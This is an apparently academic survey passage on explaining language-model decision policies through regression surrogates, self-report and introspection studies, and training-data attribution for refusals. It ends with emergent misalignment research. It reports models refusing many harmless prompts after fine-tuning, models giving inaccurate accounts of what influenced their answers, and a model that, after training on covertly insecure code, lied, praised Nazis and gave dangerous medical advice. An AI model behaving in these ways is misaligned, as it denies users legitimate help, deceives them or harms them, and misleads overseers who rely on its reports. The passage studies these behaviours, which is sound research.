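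Captured weights can reveal differences between models that accuracy does not show. Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, had five language models judge 600 loan applicants from a German dataset, half of them good risks. The models were right in 44–54% of cases, but DeepSeek-v3.2 called only 5.5% of the applicants good risks, while GPT-5.4-mini called 68% good. A model that rejects almost everyone is right about half the time on such a set, whatever its reasons. The weights also vary between models that grade other models' answers. *JudgeProfile* (2026) reports that Gemma-4-31B gave instruction-following more weight than correctness, while the older Gemma-3-27B gave empathy more weight than correctness.

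Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, used regression to capture the policies of four model families, each with and without extended reasoning. The models chose between two options, such as two drugs rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Neither option was better on every attribute. The regression used the difference between the options on each attribute, with the levels coded as −1, 0 and 1.

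Suppose the fitted weights are 1.5 for efficacy and 1 for safety. Drug A has high efficacy and low safety, drug B has medium efficacy and high safety, and they are otherwise equal. Efficacy contributes $1.5 \times 1 = 1.5$ to A's score relative to B's, and safety contributes $1 \times (-2) = -2$. The sum is $-0.5$, so the regression predicts B, with safety as the main reason for the choice. Freedman and Toni's regressions correctly predicted 80.4% of the models' choices on problems not used for fitting. A rule that weighted all attributes equally was 11% less accurate.

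### An experiment with a known policy

Nobody knows the true weights behind these choices, so we can't check whether the regression found them. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Self-Interpretability* by choosing the weights first and then training models to follow them.

They invented 100 agents, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth, for example, was always choosing between condos, and Thor between refrigerators. The options in each context differed on five attributes, such as a condo's floor area and ceiling height. For each agent, Plunkett and colleagues drew five weights at random between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. The agent always chose the option with the higher score,

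$$U(o) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \omega_i\, o_i$$

where $\omega_i$ is the weight of attribute $i$ and $o_i$ the option's value on it, rescaled so that attributes in different units are comparable.

The training data contained 5,000 choices, 50 per agent. Each example gave the two options and the agent's choice, but not the weights. Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on these examples, had each model make 50 new choices for every agent, and used logistic regression to estimate the weights behind those choices. Across the 500 attributes, the estimated weights correlated with the planted ones at .84 for GPT-4o and .87 for GPT-4o-mini.

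They also asked each model, in separate conversations, to state how heavily it was weighting each of the five attributes on a scale from −100 to 100, without giving a decision. For GPT-4o, the average of ten reports correlated at .54 with the weights recovered from its choices. For GPT-4o-mini, the correlation was .50. Before fine-tuning, the models' reports correlated with the same weights at only .10 and −.01, so common sense about condos can't explain the fine-tuned models' accuracy. The models also can't have inferred the weights from their choices, because choices and reports never appeared in the same conversation.

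This is close to a complete data-level account of a policy. The planted weights generated all the training choices, and the model could have learned the weights only from those choices. Because the weights were random, the correlation is also causal evidence that different planted weights would have led to a different policy. The account is also at a useful level of detail, because it explains the policy by the rule behind the 50 choices rather than by any particular choice. Another 50 choices made with the same weights should teach much the same policy, although Plunkett and colleagues did not test this.

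Even here, the data does not account for everything. A correlation of .84 means the planted weights explain about 71% of the variation in the recovered ones ($0.84^2 \approx 0.71$). Some of the rest is probably estimation error, since 50 choices per agent give only rough estimates. Some may come from the starting model. Plunkett and colleagues suspect that its common-sense preferences, such as for larger condos, survived the fine-tuning. An explanation based on training data also doesn't describe the mechanism that computes the choices.

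The developer of the refusing model is in a worse position because nobody generated her 200 pairs from a formula. She has to infer both the policy and which property of the data produced it.

### Asking the model

If models could report their own policies reliably, the developer could skip the regression. In human judgement research, the weights people state only partly match the weights captured from their judgements. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) lists three possible reasons for a mismatch: the judge lacks insight, judges inconsistently, or has a different attribute in mind from the cue the researcher measured.

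Language models show a similar gap. In Freedman and Toni's experiment, the attribute that a model named as most important matched the one with the most influence on its decisions, as identified by the regression, in 61.0% of cases. Near-ties between the top two attributes explain some of the mismatches. The mismatch rate was 42.0% in the quarter of cases where the top two were closest, compared with 11.0% in the quarter where they were furthest apart.

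Training can improve the reports. When Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned their models further on correct reports for half of the agents, the correlation for the other half rose to .74 and .75. It also rose for agents whose preferences the models had never been trained on, from .46 to .71 for GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 for GPT-4o-mini.

Models do badly, however, at reporting what influenced a single answer. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, gave eleven frontier models questions together with a user's suggested answer. They counted a suggestion as influential if the model adopted it but gave the same answer in at most one of four attempts when the suggestion was removed. When asked to name the information they had relied on, the models had a balanced accuracy of 0.50–0.66, where guessing gives 0.50. GPT-5 mini named the suggestion as an influence in 71% of the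 cases where it had made a difference, but also in 65% of those where it hadn't. Fine-tuning four open models on statements corrected by this removal test raised their balanced accuracy to 0.85–0.90.

Refusing the process question is also an unplanned side effect, while most research on self-report uses behaviour that researchers implanted on purpose. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, therefore collected 213 fine-tuned models from the public library Hugging Face and measured how each one's compliance with harmful requests had changed from its base model. They used these measurements to train an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe such changes. The adapter worked to some extent on models and safety categories absent from its training, so it could serve as a quick first check. Researchers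 would still have to measure behaviour to train the adapter and to find out when its descriptions are wrong.

### Introspection or a remembered fact

A model's report of its policy could be accurate either because the model draws on the process that makes its decisions, or because fine-tuning also taught it a fact, such as that Macbeth likes low ceilings, which it recalls when asked.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two conditions for introspection. One is privileged access, which requires that the report depend on internal states and that it can't be worked out from the input alone. The other is second-order computation, which requires the model to represent something about its internal states, not merely use them. They accept that the planted-weights experiment controls well for the first condition. It is unclear whether the second is met, because the model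 may have retrieved a stored fact about its preferences. Plunkett and colleagues raise this possibility and take no position on whether their models introspect.

A separate experiment by Singh and colleagues shows how a correct report can mislead. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B could often detect that someone had altered their activations. But they also reported altered activations when only the prompt had been manipulated, and they could not reliably tell the two apart even when offered both as answers. They may have detected only that something was unusual.

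Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for evidence inside the model. They repeated the planted-weights experiment with LoRA adapters on the open Qwen3 models and followed the training of the 32B model. At checkpoint 1,000, its choices already matched the planted weights well (a correlation of 0.82), but its reports hardly matched its choices (0.25). By checkpoint 3,000, the two correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although the model was never trained on reports. A model can also learn a policy without learning to describe it, because the 4B and 8B models learned to choose well but ended up with reports that correlated negatively with their choices.

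Atkinson and colleagues then removed the adapter from successive layers of the 32B model, starting from either end. The removals affected the later checkpoint's choices and reports 5–6 layers earlier than the early checkpoint's, so the preferences seem to have moved to earlier layers during training. They suspect that reports become accurate once the preferences are stored early enough for the model to put them into words using an ability it already has.

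To test this, they restricted where the 40-layer Qwen3-14B could store the preferences. The model could not report its preference weights accurately when it had adapters in every layer. Its reports were much better with adapters only in the first 10, 15 or 20 layers. Adapters only in later layers gave reports with correlations near or below zero, so the improvement didn't come simply from training fewer parameters.

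Finally, they trained 32 pairs of small adapters, each pair on one new character. In each pair, the adapter on top of the early checkpoint gave inaccurate reports, and the one on top of the later checkpoint gave accurate reports. They estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to choices and to reports. The cosine similarity between the two averaged 0.34 for the accurate adapters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. They also switched on only the matrices most important for one task, choosing or reporting, and tested the adapter on the other. The accurate adapters needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices than the inaccurate ones to recover the same share of the full effect.

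This is evidence against the simplest version of the remembered-fact account, in which the preference and the fact about it are stored separately. But one stored preference could drive both choices and reports without the model representing its own states, so this evidence doesn't meet the second condition of Singh and colleagues. Atkinson and colleagues have a weaker requirement and call an accurate report introspection if it arises from the process it describes. Much of the dispute is therefore about what "introspection" should mean.

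The comparison is also confounded, because all the accurate adapters used the later checkpoint and all the inaccurate ones used the early checkpoint. The later checkpoint's longer prior training could have produced some of the difference in other ways. Within the early checkpoint, the correlation between similarity and report accuracy was only 0.197 across 100 characters. The scores overlap too much to classify a single model with confidence, and Atkinson and colleagues acknowledge that a model with an accurate report and a low similarity might be a "correct confabulator".

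A remembered fact gives the developer good evidence about the policy as long as it remains true. If she fine-tunes the model again, its choices could change while a separately stored fact stays the same, so she would need to compare the model's reports with its choices after every round of training.

### Different weights, the same predictions

A regression that predicts every choice in a dataset may still have the wrong weights. Let $V$ be 1 if a prompt contains a violent word and $H$ be 1 if the request is harmful, and suppose the log-odds of a refusal are $-1 + w_V V + w_H H$. In the 200 pairs, $V$ and $H$ are always equal. Weights of (2, 0) and (1, 1) give the same probabilities for all such prompts and differ only when one cue occurs without the other:

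| Prompt | $V$ | $H$ | Refusal with (2, 0) | Refusal with (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do I kill my neighbour? | 1 | 1 | 73% | 73% |
| How do I bake bread? | 0 | 0 | 27% | 27% |
| How do I kill a frozen process? | 1 | 0 | 73% | 50% |
| How do I forge my landlord's signature? | 0 | 1 | 27% | 50% |

Any two weights that add up to 2 fit the first two rows equally well, including (5, −3), but software will still return a single answer. Ridge regression, for example, adds a penalty for the sum of the squared weights, which is 4 for (2, 0) and 2 for (1, 1). It ranks (1, 1) above (2, 0) even if harm has no effect on the model's decisions. The same problem affects a refusal surrogate built on SAE features that are active on the same prompts.

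More data of the same kind can't separate the effects of two cues that always occur together, and it helps only slowly if they usually do. In a linear regression on two cues with a correlation of 0.95, estimating each weight to a given precision takes about ten times as many cases as it would if the cues were uncorrelated, since $1/(1 - 0.95^2) \approx 10$. Constructing cases in which the cues vary independently works better. Atkinson and colleagues could do this easily because they drew each option's attribute values at random. The developer can do it by writing harmless prompts with violent words and harmful prompts without them. The trained model already has some probability of refusing each of these prompts, so she only has to measure it.

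The policy may also not be a weighted sum. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) notes that linear models fit human judgements well even when people combine cues in more complicated ways, because the complications usually account for little of the variation. Suppose the invented model refuses prompts with violent words *unless* they mention software. If only 3 of 100 test prompts mention software, a rule without the exception can still be right about the other 97, but the exception covers the kind of prompt the developer is trying to explain. Leaving out a cue can also distort the result, because correlated cues will take over its weight.

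### Testing a described policy

The first test of a description is to predict choices that weren't used to fit it. Interpreting the score requires a baseline, such as always guessing the more common choice, and an estimate of the best possible score. When Freedman and Toni repeated a problem with the attributes or options in a different order, or sampled again, two of a model's choices agreed only 73.3% of the time on average, so no rule based on the attributes alone could have predicted all of them. Success on this test supports the description only for cases similar to those tested.

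A harder test is to use shifted cases, in which cues that used to occur together no longer do. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, added 2,000 news texts, correctly labelled as written by a person or an AI, to a fine-tuning dataset. The resulting model classified German newspaper articles and textbook summaries more accurately than a model fine-tuned on the original dataset. On chat messages, though, it tended to take human messages for AI and AI messages for human. Someone who tested it only on the articles and summaries would have missed this and concluded that it had learned to recognise AI writing.

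The answers on the chats followed those of a simple classifier that Laubrock had trained on the base model's activations for news texts. The policy is therefore better described as classifying texts by whatever separates AI from human writing *in news*, which indicates the wrong label in chats. This description fits all three kinds of text and leads to a more specific explanation in terms of the training data, which is that every added example was a news text.

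The third test is to change a feature that the description names and see whether the model's choice changes. Finding the feature in the activations is not enough, because the model may not use it. In Laubrock's main experiments, classifiers could tell from the models' activations whether an AI had written a text, but the models did not use this information in their answers and often ranked the texts in the wrong order.

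Freedman and Toni used such changes to compare their regression with the models' stated reasons. In 314 cases, the two differed on which attribute was most important. Deleting the regression's top attribute from the prompt changed the model's decision in 59.2% of these cases, while deleting the model's stated attribute changed it in 36.0%. Setting the attribute to "medium" for both options gave similar results (59.6% and 30.6%), so the difference doesn't depend on prompts with missing information. The regression was the better guide, but the stated attribute often mattered too.

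The developer can run the same kind of test by editing prompts. If violent words cause the refusals, the model should refuse less often when she replaces "kill" with "terminate" in the process question, and more often when she adds "killer" to a request for a bread recipe. The first edit also makes the question sound more technical, which could itself reduce refusals. She should also try other harmless words, such as "stop", and add technical detail while leaving "kill" in place. Changing a violence feature inside the model would test the mechanism rather than the policy, and may create activations that no prompt would produce.

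## Can training examples be tied to a change in the policy?

After fitting a surrogate to her model's refusals, a developer can ask how each training pair changes the surrogate. Habibi and colleagues fitted their weighted sum of 75 SAE features for this purpose, and call the method Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution (SMDA). Chen, Luo and Pan developed Mechanistic Data Attribution, which starts from a known part of the model, such as an attention head. SMDA instead starts from labelled features and a measure of the behaviour, so a researcher can apply it to refusals without first finding the circuit that produces them.

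SMDA attributes changes in the surrogate's weights to training pairs. Those changes explain the model's policy only to the extent that the surrogate's weights reflect the model's behavior.

### From a training pair to a change in weights

The training set resembles the invented one. It has 100 harmful prompts with refusals, taken from the data of Bianchi and colleagues, and 100 ordinary requests with helpful answers from Alpaca. Habibi and colleagues put "I can't provide this." in front of every refusal, because their measure of refusal is the log-probability that a response begins with "I can't". The method has five steps:

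1. Choose a layer. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, removing a refusal direction at layer 10 stopped the model from refusing any of 16 harmful prompts, and adding it made the model refuse 15 of 16 harmless ones.
2. Choose features. Habibi and colleagues kept the 75 SAE features at that layer whose average activity differed by more than 0.1 between harmful and harmless prompts.
3. Fit the surrogate on a separate set of several thousand evaluation prompts.
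4. Take a single gradient step on one training pair, then run the evaluation prompts again and measure how the activations and refusal scores have changed.
5. Calculate the resulting change in the surrogate's weights, go back to the original model and repeat with the next pair.

The surrogate is a ridge regression. Let $X$ be a table of activations with one row per prompt and one column per feature, $Y$ the list of refusal scores, and $\lambda$ the penalty on large weights. The fitted weights are

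$$W = U^{-1}X^{\top}Y, \qquad U = X^{\top}X + \lambda I$$

Suppose the gradient step changes the activations by $\Delta X$ and the scores by $\Delta Y$. Since $UW = X^{\top}Y$ holds before and after the step, both sides must change by the same amount. Leaving out products of two small changes gives

$$\Delta U\,W + U\,\Delta W \approx \Delta X^{\top}Y + X^{\top}\Delta Y$$

and therefore

$$\Delta W \approx \underbrace{U^{-1}\left(\Delta X^{\top}Y - \Delta U\,W\right)}_{\text{activation part}} + \underbrace{U^{-1}X^{\top}\Delta Y}_{\text{output part}}, \qquad \Delta U = \Delta X^{\top}X + X^{\top}\Delta X$$

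The activation part comes from changes in how strongly the features respond to the evaluation prompts, and the output part from changes in the refusal scores. Habibi and colleagues estimate $\Delta X$ only for features that were already active on a prompt, so the estimate omits features that the training step switches on.

The pairs are ranked by an influence score, the sum of the 75 weight changes, each multiplied by the weight itself. The score is positive if the pair pushes the weights further in the direction they already point.

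### One feature and two prompts

To check the formula with a single feature, suppose its activations on two prompts are 1 and 2, the refusal scores are 2 and 3, and the penalty is 1. (Real log-probabilities are never positive, but positive scores keep the arithmetic simple.) Then $U = 1^2 + 2^2 + 1 = 6$ and $X^{\top}Y = 1 \times 2 + 2 \times 3 = 8$, so the weight is $8/6 \approx 1.333$.

Now a training step raises the first activation by 0.1 and the second refusal score by 0.3. The activation part needs $\Delta X^{\top}Y = 0.1 \times 2 = 0.2$ and $\Delta U = 2 \times 0.1 \times 1 = 0.2$:

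$$\frac{0.2 - 0.2 \times 1.333}{6} \approx -0.011 \qquad\qquad \frac{2 \times 0.3}{6} = 0.100$$

The second number is the output part. The two parts add up to a predicted rise of 0.089 in the weight. Refitting the regression with activations of 1.1 and 2 and scores of 2 and 3.3 gives a weight of $8.8/6.21 \approx 1.417$, an actual rise of 0.084. The approximation is good here because the changes are small.

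### Weights and refusals can change separately

If the step had changed only the activation and neither refusal score, the weight would still have fallen, from 1.333 to 1.320. If both activations doubled to 2 and 4 while the scores stayed at 2 and 3, the weight would drop to 0.762. The model would refuse as readily as before, but each unit of the feature's activation would go with a smaller rise in the refusal score. The drop in weight may therefore reflect a real change inside the model without any change in its policy.

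The refusal scores can also change without changing the weight. If they go from 2 and 3 to 2.2 and 2.9, $X^{\top}Y$ is still 8 and the weight stays at 1.333, although the model has become more likely to refuse one prompt and less likely to refuse the other. With 75 features and 5,000 prompts, there are at least 4,925 independent ways for the refusal scores to change without changing any weight. Habibi and colleagues' method therefore cannot detect a training pair's effect on refusals if the effect runs through something the selected features don't capture, a limitation they acknowledge.

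*Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes standards for explaining how a model's behaviour shifts after an intervention such as fine-tuning. One standard is that an explanation should give less weight to internal differences that also appear when the behaviour is stable. The activation part doesn't meet this standard on its own. The output part comes closer, because $U^{-1}X^{\top}\Delta Y$ is a ridge regression that predicts the change in refusal scores from the original activations, so it is zero if no refusal score changes.

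The two parts are also not separate causal routes through the model, although Habibi and colleagues describe them as independent pathways. If training makes a violence feature more active and the extra activity makes the model refuse, the same effect appears in both $\Delta X$ and $\Delta Y$. To separate the routes, a researcher would have to run the updated model with the original model's activations at layer 10 and measure how much of the change in refusals remains.

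Ciaperoni and colleagues made this kind of swap in a small Qwen model that they had fine-tuned on bad medical advice. They measured how often the model recommended urgent care on 93 prompts about emergencies. Copying in the original model's activations at the third-to-last layer raised the rate by 11.8 percentage points, while copying them in at the third layer had no significant effect.

### How well the surrogate predicts refusals

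A language model judged whether Llama's full responses were refusals, and Habibi and colleagues checked how often the surrogate predicted these judgements on prompts they had held back from the fit. They did this for three sets of prompts:

| Evaluation prompts | Surrogate's accuracy | Always guessing the more common outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 5,326 harmful | 67.3% | 62.6% |
| 3,986 harmful, half of them refused | 63.9% | 50.0% |
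| 2,500 harmful and 2,500 harmless | 69.6% | 68.0% |

The second row is the best evidence that the features carry some information about which harmful requests the model refuses. The third row is much weaker evidence than it looks. In the full collection of 11,000 prompts, the model refused 62.7% of the harmful ones and 1.2% of the harmless ones. A rule that predicts refusal only for harmful prompts, and for all of them, would therefore be right about 81% of the time on an equal mix of harmful and harmless prompts. The surrogate was right only 69.6% of the time, even though Habibi and colleagues selected its features for distinguishing harmful from harmless prompts.

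Part of the problem is the refusal score, since about 12% of the refusals did not start with "I can't". A randomly chosen refused prompt has a higher score than a randomly chosen answered one only about 76% of the time. Even a surrogate that predicted every score perfectly would therefore make mistakes about which prompts the model refuses.

### The sign of a weight

Habibi and colleagues interpret the weights as showing where the model's safety training falls short. On the 5,326 harmful prompts, eight of the ten largest weights are negative, including some for features that represent harmful content. For example, a feature for requests to characterise religious or ethnic groups has a weight of −3.14, so the surrogate predicts compliance when it is active. They think the model detects such requests but hasn't learned to refuse them.

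The model's behaviour also provides evidence about this feature. The model refused 32.0% of the 50 prompts that activated the feature most strongly, compared with a baseline of 42.9%, and it refused less often as the feature became more active.

However, a negative weight in this surrogate is generally poor evidence of a safety gap, because the regression has no intercept, the constant that sets the prediction for a prompt with no active features. Without one, the predicted log-probability for such a prompt is 0, which means certain refusal, and only negative weights can lower predictions to a realistic level. If both refusal scores in the one-feature example were −28, the feature would have nothing to do with refusal, but its weight would still be $(-28 - 56)/6 = -14$.

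One of the worked examples in the SMDA paper has the same problem. The model complied with a request for a story that portrays people with a genetic mutation as inferior. The features' contributions add up to about −31, below the surrogate's cut-off of −27.95, so the surrogate correctly predicts compliance. A feature for manipulation and abuse contributes −6.48, and one for discrimination contributes −6.03. If every feature had been half as active, the total would have been about −15.5 and the surrogate would have predicted a refusal. By this arithmetic, a prompt with fainter signs of harm is more likely to get a refusal.

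The cut-off log-probability of −27.95 corresponds to a probability of less than one in a trillion. Habibi and colleagues take this to mean that "I can't" is improbable even for prompts the model refuses. But in their later retraining experiment, the starting model gave "I can't" an average probability of 0.631 on harmful prompts. These results are hard to reconcile, which is another reason not to read much into the signs.

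A positive weight can also mislead. In five of six regressions, the largest positive weight belongs to a feature for general informational requests. The feature's weight on the harmful prompts is +5.12, although refusals are less common when it is active (correlation −0.209). Habibi and colleagues call this a regularisation artefact. They think the ridge regression uses the feature to offset the strong negative weights of other features.

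Statisticians call this pattern suppression. *Role of Suppressor Variables in Primary Prevention Obesity Research* uses the term "negative suppression" when a variable's weight has the opposite sign to its correlation with the outcome. *Explainable AI needs formalization* gives the example of a model that predicts a disease from blood pressure. Age may have no connection with the disease, but blood pressure rises with age, so the model predicts better if it gives age a weight to correct the blood pressure reading.

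*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) illustrates this with two features. One contains the answer plus some noise, and the other contains only that noise. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the answer perfectly, so the noise feature needs a weight even though it is unrelated to the answer. This example has no ridge penalty, so the penalty may not be the cause of the odd weight in SMDA either. Whatever the cause, if a training pair raised that weight from 5.1 to 5.3, that would not mean the pair had taught the model to refuse ordinary questions.

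### A refusal about a warthog

One training example pairs a request for a story about murdering a warthog with a refusal. Habibi and colleagues calculated how a training step on this pair changes all 75 weights and ranked the changes by how unusual they were compared with the effects of the other 199 pairs. The most unusual change was a 0.298 increase in the weight of a feature for violent or sadistic scenes, which is the feature one would expect such a refusal to affect.

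But the step also changed the weights of features with no obvious connection to warthogs. The weight for requests about religious and ethnic groups rose by 0.532, and the weight for trivia and everyday productivity questions rose by 0.944, more than three times as much as the weight for violence did. The weight for copyright permissions fell by 0.126. Habibi and colleagues call this cross-feature interference, and they consider making it measurable to be their most significant practical contribution.

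The model may well have changed in this way, since training on one prompt does affect responses to others. But the regression can also produce spillover by itself. Suppose a violence feature has an activation of 1 on two prompts, and a copyright feature has an activation of 1 on the second prompt only. A training step raises the refusal score of the first prompt by 1 and changes nothing else. With a penalty of 1, the weight for violence rises by 0.4 and the weight for copyright falls by 0.2:

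$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 \\ -0.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The model treats the copyright prompt exactly as before. The weight for copyright falls only because the regression now predicts more refusal whenever the violence feature is active, and the lower copyright weight offsets part of that increase for the second prompt.

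Step 4 of the method already produces the data to tell these cases apart. After the training step on the warthog pair, Habibi and colleagues have a new refusal score for every evaluation prompt. If the scores rose for requests to stereotype religious groups, the training step spilled over to those requests; otherwise, the spillover is only in the weights.

The way the changes are ranked also affects which pairs look faulty. Habibi and colleagues suggest that one refusal, of a request to compare the advantages of different penis sizes, may teach the model to be less informative in general. This time they ranked the changes by size, and the largest was a rise of 2.374 in the weight for ordinary informational requests. That rise was only 0.46 standard deviations above average compared with the effects of the other pairs, so the pair would hardly have stood out under the ranking used for the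 warthog.

Comparing types of training pair is more informative than looking at a single pair's profile. Both the refusals and the helpful answers raised the weight for requests about religious and ethnic groups, so a rise alone doesn't show that a pair taught the model to refuse such requests. The refusals raised the weight considerably more. This difference came mainly from the output part, since both types changed the feature's activity about equally.

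Ciaperoni and colleagues recommend a similar control, which they call a placebo. They trained a second model with the same settings, but on correct medical advice instead of bad advice. Only the bad advice significantly changed how often the model recommended urgent care, so fine-tuning on medical text in general did not cause the change.

### Different weights for one model

Habibi and colleagues fitted a separate surrogate to each set of evaluation prompts. The language model was the same each time, with no training in between, but some weights changed sign:

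| Feature | Harmful prompts | Harmful, half refused | Harmful and harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright permission requests | +1.42 | +0.92 | −1.84 |
| General benign enquiries | −0.14 | −0.68 | +3.46 |
| Avoiding risks and verifying claims | −1.23 | −1.07 | +1.07 |

The copyright weights in the first and last columns differ by about 26 times the change that the warthog pair caused. These weights could all be correct, because a weighted sum can only approximate the policy, and the best approximation for harmful prompts may differ from the best one for a mixture. The weight the model gives to copyright requests therefore has no definite value until someone specifies the prompts. Weights are also not unique when cues always occur together.

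The influence scores of the training pairs also depend on the choice of prompts. The rankings of the 200 pairs agreed well between the two large sets of harmful prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.86, but the smaller of these sets was a subsample of the larger. Agreement with the mixed set was lower, at 0.63–0.72.

With smaller samples, even the broad comparison between refusals and helpful answers was unstable. On the mixed set, refusals scored an average of 0.72 standard deviations higher than helpful answers. On three random samples of 2,000 harmful prompts, the difference ranged from 0.20 to −1.04, so helpful answers scored higher in at least one sample. These comparisons covered the same training steps and differed only in the prompts used to describe the steps' effects. Habibi and colleagues therefore advise using large evaluation sets that resemble the prompts the model will receive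 in use.

### Retraining without the flagged pairs

SMDA could still be useful for finding bad training data, even if its weights are hard to interpret. Habibi and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the model on all 200 pairs and on two reduced sets.

To remove pairs automatically, they flagged a helpful answer if its influence score was higher than the median refusal's, and a refusal if its score was lower than the median helpful answer's. This removed 86 pairs, 47 of them refusals. If the scores were unrelated to the type of pair, each rule would flag about half of its group, for a total of about 100 pairs. The score therefore separated the two types only slightly better than chance.

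The rule also treats a high score as movement towards refusal, which it often isn't. The score rises when a weight moves further in its current direction, and most of the large weights are negative. The warthog pair moved the negative weight for requests about religious groups towards zero, which contributes between −1.3 and −1.7 to the pair's score, depending on the surrogate. A refusal can therefore get a lower score for correcting the kind of gap that Habibi and colleagues want safety training to close.

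Two of the researchers chose the other reduced set by hand, reviewing 48 refusals whose scores had moved most strongly in the unexpected direction. They marked a refusal for removal if none of its ten most affected features was both relevant to the prompt and pushed the right way, and 34 refusals met this test. Agreement between the two was moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

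A language model then judged the beginnings of each model's responses to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The counts below follow from the published precision and recall:

| Model | Training pairs (refusals + helpful answers) | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | none | 74 | 4 | 85.0% |
| All pairs | 100 + 100 | 97 | 38 | 79.5% |
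| Automatic removal | 53 + 61 | 96 | 36 | 80.0% |
| Human-assisted removal | 66 + 100 | 96 | 28 | 84.0% |

Automatic removal improved accuracy by 0.5 percentage points over training on all pairs, or one prompt out of 200. Human-assisted removal improved it by 4.5 points, or nine prompts. The starting model was still the most accurate, because it refused only four harmless prompts.

A developer may accept some needless refusals to stop more harmful answers, so accuracy isn't the only reasonable criterion. Human-assisted removal had a higher F1 score, which combines precision and recall, than the starting model (0.857 versus 0.832). When Habibi and colleagues scored all 5,000 mixed prompts by the probability of "I can't", average correctness was also highest after human-assisted removal, at 0.867, compared with 0.843 after training on all pairs, 0.842 after automatic removal and 0.812 for the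 starting model.

A simpler explanation for these gains is that training on a smaller share of refusals might make a model refuse less often, no matter *which* refusals are removed. Refusals made up 50% of the full training set, 46% after automatic removal and 40% after human-assisted removal. The number of harmless prompts refused fell from 38 to 36 to 28. The reduced sets also meant fewer training steps.

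To rule this out, Habibi and colleagues would have needed to remove 34 refusals at random and retrain. They didn't run this control, though Chen, Luo and Pan did compare their selected samples with random ones. In a second control, human reviewers could choose 34 refusals from the prompts and responses alone, to test whether the feature profiles helped them. A reviewer might well question a refusal about a warthog story without knowing about SAE features.

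Habibi and colleagues call the experiment preliminary. They note that it used one random seed, that the prompts for selecting pairs overlapped with those for testing, and that the gains can't yet be credited to their selection criterion. They recommend using SMDA to decide which pairs a person should review first, rather than to filter pairs automatically.

### The policy or the surrogate

Habibi and colleagues argue that interpretability research has a gap between understanding a model's parts and understanding its decisions. A refusal direction may show that a model can recognise harm, but not which training pair changed the link between a particular kind of harm and refusal. SMDA provides this information for every pair and every feature, and anyone can check the arithmetic. The results also suggest hypotheses that a ranking of 200 pairs would not, for example that a refusal about an animal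 story affects how the model treats requests about religious groups.

The paper describes its result in two ways. The discussion says the weights "encode how the model weighs [the features] when choosing whether to refuse", while the limitations section says the attributions are to the symbolic policy and not to the full model. The evidence supports only the second, more modest claim. The calculation shows how one training step from the starting model changes the weights of a particular regression on a particular set of prompts. The real fine-tuning runs had dozens of steps, and the calculation has been tried on only one model, one SAE and one behaviour.

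Intervening on the features would test the stronger claim. If the feature for religious and ethnic groups really has a weight of −3.14 in the model, reducing its activity by 1 should raise the log-probability of "I can't" by about 3.14. Habibi and colleagues intervened on the refusal direction to choose a layer, but they did not intervene on the 75 features.

In an earlier paper, *Beyond Accuracy*, the same team (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) used interventions to test a rule. They trained two small models to turn English requests into database queries, but included the names of the database's columns in the training of only one. The model trained without the names still got 93.5% of table and column names right, so it was hard to tell from its accuracy that it wasn't looking them up.

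They then changed a column name in the prompt, checked whether the model's preferred answer changed, and tried to restore the original answer by copying in activations from the unchanged prompt. The restoration also had to work at the same layer across examples. The model trained with the names passed all these checks in 76% of cases, and the other model in 59%. The gap is modest, and 59% is high for a model that never learned to use the names. However, the checks do concern what happens inside the model.

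The developer of the invented model would do better to start with the refusal scores than with the weights. She could take one training step on the neighbour pair and measure how the refusal score changes for hundreds of prompts, including harmless ones with violent words, harmful ones without them, and requests for recipes. Those changes are changes in the policy, whatever surrogate she fits afterwards. If the scores rise mainly for prompts with violent words, a regression on features can help her describe the pattern. This would be evidence about one small step from the starting model. To find out what the pair contributed to the finished model, she would still need to retrain on the full dataset with and without it.

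## Does the explanation lie in particular examples or in something they share?

Suppose the developer retrains without the neighbour pair and the refusal rate drops a little. She still doesn't know whether the effect came from that pair or from something it shares with the other 99 refusals. The best evidence comes from research on emergent misalignment, where some researchers have changed a property shared by all the training examples and others have removed selected examples.

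### The same code for a different reason

Jan Betley and colleagues reported emergent misalignment in 2025. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts how the 2025 team fine-tuned a model to answer Python tasks with insecure code that users had not asked for and were not warned about. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The rate of misaligned answers depended on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, but only 6% of answers to a set of 48 questions fixed in advance.

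The control was a second dataset with almost the same code, but here the users asked for insecure code and gave an educational reason, such as a security course. In the original tests, models trained on this dataset did not become broadly misaligned.

The code appears in both datasets, so it can't explain why one model became misaligned and the other did not. The datasets differ in what the responses suggest about the assistant's intent. In the first, the assistant gives vulnerable code to a user who doesn't suspect anything, and in the second it gives the same code to a user who wants it. This apparent intent depends on the prompt and response together, so someone who ranked the insecure programs by influence and read only the code would not find it.

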